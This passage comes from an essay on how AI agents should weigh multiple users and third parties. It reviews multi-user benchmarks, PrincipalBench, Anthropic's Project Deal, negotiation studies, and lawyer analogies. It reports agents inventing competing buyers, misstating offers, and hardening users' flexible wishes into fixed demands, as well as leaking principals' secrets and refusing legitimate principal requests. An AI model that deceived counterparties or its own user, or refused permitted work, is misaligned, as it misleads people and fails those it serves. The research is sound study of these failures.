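Training on single users can't teach a model how much weight to give one user relative to another. With one user, the sum is just that user's weight times their utility, so any positive weight leads to the same best action. A million such conversations might teach a model what people like Ana want and what people like Ben want, but not how to weigh one against the other. Yang and colleagues warn that when two people's instructions arrive together, a model may favour whoever sounds more assertive. The relative weights therefore have to come from a chain of command or from one of the welfare rules for combining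 ratings.

### Agents with a chain of command

Yang and colleagues tested 26 models on three kinds of office task. In the instruction task, colleagues of different rank make requests that may clash. For example, a chief executive might halt work on new models while an engineer asks to continue and to post updates on a personal blog. The agent must choose which instructions to follow and carry them out. In the privacy task, the agent guards information such as a salary database, which the head of human resources may consult but an engineer may not. Some users falsely claim to have permission or press for an answer. In the scheduling task, the agent arranges a meeting for people who may reveal their availability only when asked.

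These are the scores out of 100 for four of the strongest models and the weakest:

| Model | Choosing instructions | Carrying them out | Protecting private data | Serving authorised users | Scheduling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 89.0 | 92.2 | 98.1 | 92.9 | 80.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.9 | 93.1 | 91.1 | 84.1 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 97.3 | 93.4 | 98.6 | 73.9 | 64.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 96.9 | 89.3 | 99.9 | 60.4 | 68.5 |
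| Llama 3 8B | 14.8 | 29.8 | 82.2 | 59.2 | 23.0 |

The best models usually identify whose instructions take priority, but they are worse at protecting data while staying helpful. GPT-5.6 Sol revealed almost nothing to the wrong people, but it also failed to help many people who were entitled to an answer. Some models became worse at protecting data as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5's privacy score, for example, fell from 99.7 in the first round to 91.1 in the tenth.

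Conflict also made instructions harder to carry out. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 94.2% when colleagues' requests were compatible and 86.8% when they clashed. But having several users only partly explains the difficulty. When the researchers gave four older models only the top-ranked person's request from each clash, two did better, one did about the same, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse.

A scheduling test of the same four models gives clearer evidence. Success rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everyone, with the same calendars and constraints. The models could often solve the timetable but lost track of the separate people involved.

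All of these tasks have a right answer because Yang and colleagues fixed the priorities in advance. The higher-ranked person's instruction prevails, only people on a list may see the data, and everyone whose attendance is required counts equally in scheduling. The benchmark therefore measures how well models obey a policy, and Yang and colleagues leave finding the weights to future work. Flatmates have no ranks to settle their conflicts, but a model might still apply its own hierarchy. When the prompt gave junior staff authority over people with grander titles, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points, which suggests it relied partly on the titles.

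*Harness-MU* (Fan, Nie and Dai, 2026) moves the enforcement of permissions outside the model. Ordinary software determines each person's permissions, a separate copy of the model answers each person, and a final check blocks any reply containing forbidden information. In tests with four models, this protected private data against every attack in the benchmark and raised accuracy on instructions by up to 48.9 points.

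The system takes its weights from rank, so Ana and Ben would get one half each. It also requires every action to meet the essential goals of the highest-ranked people. If Ana and Ben have equal rank and each calls Saturday essential, no action can meet both goals, so F is empty and the objective has no maximiser. This happens because the system treats both wishes as absolute. If it treated them as strong preferences, the weighted sum would have a maximum again, and the remaining dispute would be about the weights.

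### Agents loyal to one side

Many agents avoid this problem by acting for one person against another. Li and Shi (2026) argue in *Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* that an agent that tries to help whoever is talking to it has the wrong objective. Their benchmark, PrincipalBench, tests whether an agent stays loyal to its principal while another AI model, playing the other party, probes and pressures it. Li works for Pine AI, whose agents negotiate bills and handle complaints by phone, and so has a commercial interest in treating loyalty to the customer as the goal.

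In Li and Shi's main example, an agent is selling a used car for $15,000. The owner has privately told it that her minimum is $12,000, and that it must not reveal this or that she is keen to sell. When the buyer asks for the lowest price she would take, the agent says $12,000. The buyer then offers $11,500 in cash, take it or leave it. The agent accepts and adds that the seller is "pretty motivated". Li and Shi regard pleasing the buyer at the owner's expense as a form of sycophancy that, like other forms, comes from training on approval.

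An agent could protect the secret by refusing to talk, so the benchmark also includes reasonable requests from the principal, such as summarising her own notes. Li and Shi ran 13 models on 36 of the benchmark's 75 scenarios, with three system prompts. "Harm" means the agent failed its principal, either by giving something away or by refusing a legitimate request.

| Models | Harm | Refused a legitimate request | Leaked a secret |
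|---|---|---|---|
| Nine models, including Claude Opus and DeepSeek-V3.1 | 5.5% to 19.5% | 14% | 12% |
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5 and Qwen3.5-27B | 53.6% to 75.3% | 67% | 3% |

The remaining model, GLM-4.6, was in between at 46%. The worst three were poor agents mostly because they wouldn't do what their principals asked. They leaked less often than the others.

Li and Shi argue that this trade-off is structural. They wrote seven rules for agents, including one to treat the other party as a stranger whose claims prove nothing. The rules kept harm at or below 20% for the nine better models, but not for the other three. Training small models to imitate a larger one that followed the rules reduced one fault only by increasing the other. After two rounds of training, a small Qwen model leaked in 9 of 108 tests and refused legitimate requests in 35. After five rounds, it leaked in 19 and refused in 32.

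Some of the trade-off may come from agents not knowing whom they are talking to, which makes the limit look less fixed. The rules sometimes led a model to mistake its own principal for the stranger, and it refused the principal's requests in 9 of 12 cases designed to provoke this mistake. When each message was labeled with its speaker, it refused in only 3, and leaks did not increase. The attempts to train the trade-off away also used only small models.

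None of the benchmark's categories covers misleading the buyer. Li and Shi cite evidence that this omission matters. Anthropic found that training Claude Opus 4.7 in business skills and in resisting hostile agents had contributed to dishonesty. Dropping that training made Opus 4.8 more honest, but also easier to scam and worse at negotiating.

### Does the better model win?

The most realistic test so far used people's own belongings. For Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 employees told Claude what they wanted to buy and sell, and agents then haggled for them without further instructions. Anthropic ran four versions of the market, and in two of them it randomly assigned each person's agent either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5.

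People represented by Opus, the stronger model, completed about two more deals than people represented by Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was.

The people represented by Haiku, the weaker agent, hardly noticed the disadvantage. On a seven-point scale where the midpoint, 4, meant fair, deals made by Opus scored 4.05 and those made by Haiku scored 4.06. Of the 28 people who had each model once in the mixed markets, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that chance could easily produce. A company that trained on such ratings would learn little about which agent had served people better, even before it considered the people on the other side of the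 deals. The participants were colleagues trading cheap goods, however, and people might watch more closely when selling a house.

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, found a similar advantage when nine older models haggled over cars, electronics and property. The seller's model mattered more than the buyer's. With GPT-3.5 as the seller, the discount varied by 2.6 percentage points between the best and worst buyers, while with GPT-3.5 as the buyer, it varied by 14.9 points depending on the seller.

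Larger models are not always better negotiators, though. Zhu and colleagues found that size helped within one family of models, but *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports no consistently strong link between size and results. Specific training can matter more. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a model with 30 billion parameters that was trained to bargain reached a deal with a stubborn seller 40% of the time, compared with 6.6% for GPT-5.4. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told agents what their opponents valued. The agents understood this information but didn't reliably get better deals, and the opening offers largely determined the outcome.

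Two capable agents can also lose some of the gains they are dividing by negotiating too slowly. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), simulated buyers and sellers reached agreement at least 98% of the time, and their deals captured about 95% of the possible gains before accounting for delay. But they took three rounds on average, where ideally rational bargainers would need one or two. Losses from delay reduced the captured gains to about 66%, compared with 93% to 100% for the rational benchmark. How much this matters outside the simulation depends on how much delay reduces the value of real deals.

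Giving each user the kind of AI help they like best can leave a group with smaller total gains. In *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 243 people bargained in groups of three. They could have an AI adviser, a coach, or a delegate that acted for them. The adviser was the favourite of 44% and the delegate of 19%, yet only access to the delegate significantly raised the group's total gains. The AI's proposals were better for the group than people's own, but people with an adviser or coach often changed or ignored them.

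### What changes when the user is present

In most of these tests, the user gives instructions and then takes no further part. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, compared agents that worked without further input with ones that could consult a user during the negotiation. They tested eight models in seven bargaining games, with another AI model playing the user.

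| | No user present | User takes part | User says only "I'll leave it to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the user's payout | – | +13.7% | −0.3% |
| Agents that misled or wrongly pressured the other side | 2.6% | 5.5% | 3.7% |
| Agents that misled or wrongly pressured their own user | – | 14.3% | 8.6% |

The largest gains came in haggling over a price and splitting $100, where more for one side means less for the other. Pan and colleagues found no significant gain in the two games where people valued several items differently and could both benefit from a good trade. A user's involvement seems to have helped agents claim a larger share more than it helped them find better deals for both sides.

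The misconduct brought no measurable advantage. Agents made false statements about the offers so far and threatened to turn to other buyers who didn't exist. They also presented a user's flexible wishes as fixed demands in 17% of negotiations, up from 3%. One user called a target "not a hard minimum", but the agent told the other side it was non-negotiable. If Ana's agent did this to Ben, they could fall out over a demand she never made.

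In the most informative case, the user was passive, contributing nothing and gaining nothing, but misconduct still rose. Pan and colleagues can't say why, and real users may affect agents differently. When users took part fully, longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misconduct towards the other side.

### The case for taking sides

Defenders of per-user service can point to lawyers, who argue for one client and leave justice to the court. This division of labour has advantages. Someone looking only for evidence in Ben's favour is more likely to find the message he sent at six than an investigator who has already decided he was careless. People also confide more in a listener who is on their side, and an advocate protects people who argue badly when their opponents are more skilled.

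In *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure*, Pattison, Boulos and colleagues (2026) want AI agents to play a similar role online. An agent could negotiate terms or challenge unfair charges for people who can't afford a lawyer or a broker. This argument is strong when a customer faces a large company, because the company already has people arguing its side. It is weaker if richer customers can buy better agents, and the prices in Anthropic's market suggest they might want to.

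A court works because a judge hears both lawyers and knows that each is partisan. After the dinner, nobody hears both assistants. Ana is both the client and the person who decides whether to apologise, so she makes that decision after hearing only her own side's argument. She may not realise that the argument is partisan, since people in the earlier experiments called approving and disapproving assistants objective about equally often.

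Most lawsuits settle without a judge, but the parties know that a court will decide if they fail to agree, which limits what each can demand. A buyer can walk away from an overpriced bicycle, but Ben could walk away only by moving out.

Ana and Ben could hear both sides themselves if each assistant wrote the best honest case for its user and both people read both cases. One-sided help would then do much less damage, because both would know that each case was an argument for one side and not an impartial judgment.

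The American Bar Association's Model Rules, on which most US states base their rules for lawyers, also require lawyers to give clients candid advice. A good lawyer makes Ana's case to the other side and tells her in private where it is weak. The comparison therefore supports helping her write a persuasive message to Ben, but not telling her that she did nothing wrong when her own account suggests otherwise.

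### One firm for both sides

The comparison is also difficult because Ana and Ben use the same assistant. Under the Model Rules, a lawyer may not represent two clients who are suing each other, even if both consent, and one lawyer's conflict of interest usually applies to the whole firm. Outside court, a lawyer may sometimes act for people with opposed interests, but only if the lawyer reasonably believes both will be well served and both give informed consent, confirmed in writing. No one asks Ana or Ben for consent, and the company probably doesn't know they are in conflict.

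Some of the reasons for these rules apply only weakly to separate chats. A law firm might use one client's secrets to help the other, or neglect the client who pays less. If the assistant has no access to Ben's conversation when it answers Ana, it can't use his secrets to help her. It also has no fee to gain by favouring her. Giving both people the same model may even be fairer than giving one of them a stronger model.

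A law firm that assured both opponents they were certain to win would mislead at least one of them, and using separate offices wouldn't excuse it. An assistant would also mislead at least one user if, given the same facts, it told Ana that Ben was entirely to blame and told Ben that Ana was. Candid advice to each would avoid this, though a law firm would still need both clients' consent.

The calendar agent is closer to the case these rules address, because it sees both people's information and has to choose between them. Lawyers in such situations can instead mediate, provided the parties understand that the mediator represents neither of them. An agent with two principals could likewise tell Ana and Ben at the start that it represents neither, and ask them to agree in advance on how it should settle a clash.

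### Developers' rules on third parties

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidance on how their models should treat people who are affected but aren't users. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) listed preventing "serious harm to users or others" among the company's aims, but few people would call it serious harm if Ben never got an apology.

The current version, from October 2026, gives a model broader grounds for considering Ben. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announces guidance organised around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimising harm includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected". Both values would cover Ben. But OpenAI calls faithfulness to human intent the foundation of its approach,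 and describes users as directing the model's work within limits that the company and developers set. Ben is outside that chain of command because he gives no instructions.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and judged them similar in philosophy and in practice, so the new wording may change little. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases, which include quarrels in which both people behaved badly.

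Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says that Claude should help society as well as the people it works with or on behalf of. *Avoiding harm*, a chapter of Anthropic's guidance for Claude, says that when users and third parties are in conflict, Claude must try to do what is most beneficial, like a contractor who builds what clients want but won't break the safety codes that protect other people.

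Those two ideas can lead to different answers. A safety code stops a builder from bringing down the neighbour's wall, but usually not from blocking some of the neighbour's light. An assistant that followed this model would protect Ben from serious wrongs and otherwise do what Ana wants. Doing what is most beneficial would mean weighing his smaller losses too, which is closer to the corrected objective that subtracts a share of his loss from the score for Ana's reply. Anthropic adds that harm through someone else's free choice is generally less bad than direct harm, and that Claude should hold its unrequested actions to a higher standard. Claude would therefore be judged more leniently for giving a verdict that Ana requests, and that hurts Ben only if she acts on it, than for suggesting unprompted that she stop speaking to him.

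Neither company's published summary specifies how much weight Ben's interests get, and stated aims are not evidence of how the models behave. In tests in spring 2026, the consumer versions of Claude and ChatGPT often cleared both sides of a quarrel. Those tests took place after Anthropic published its constitution but before OpenAI revised its Model Spec.
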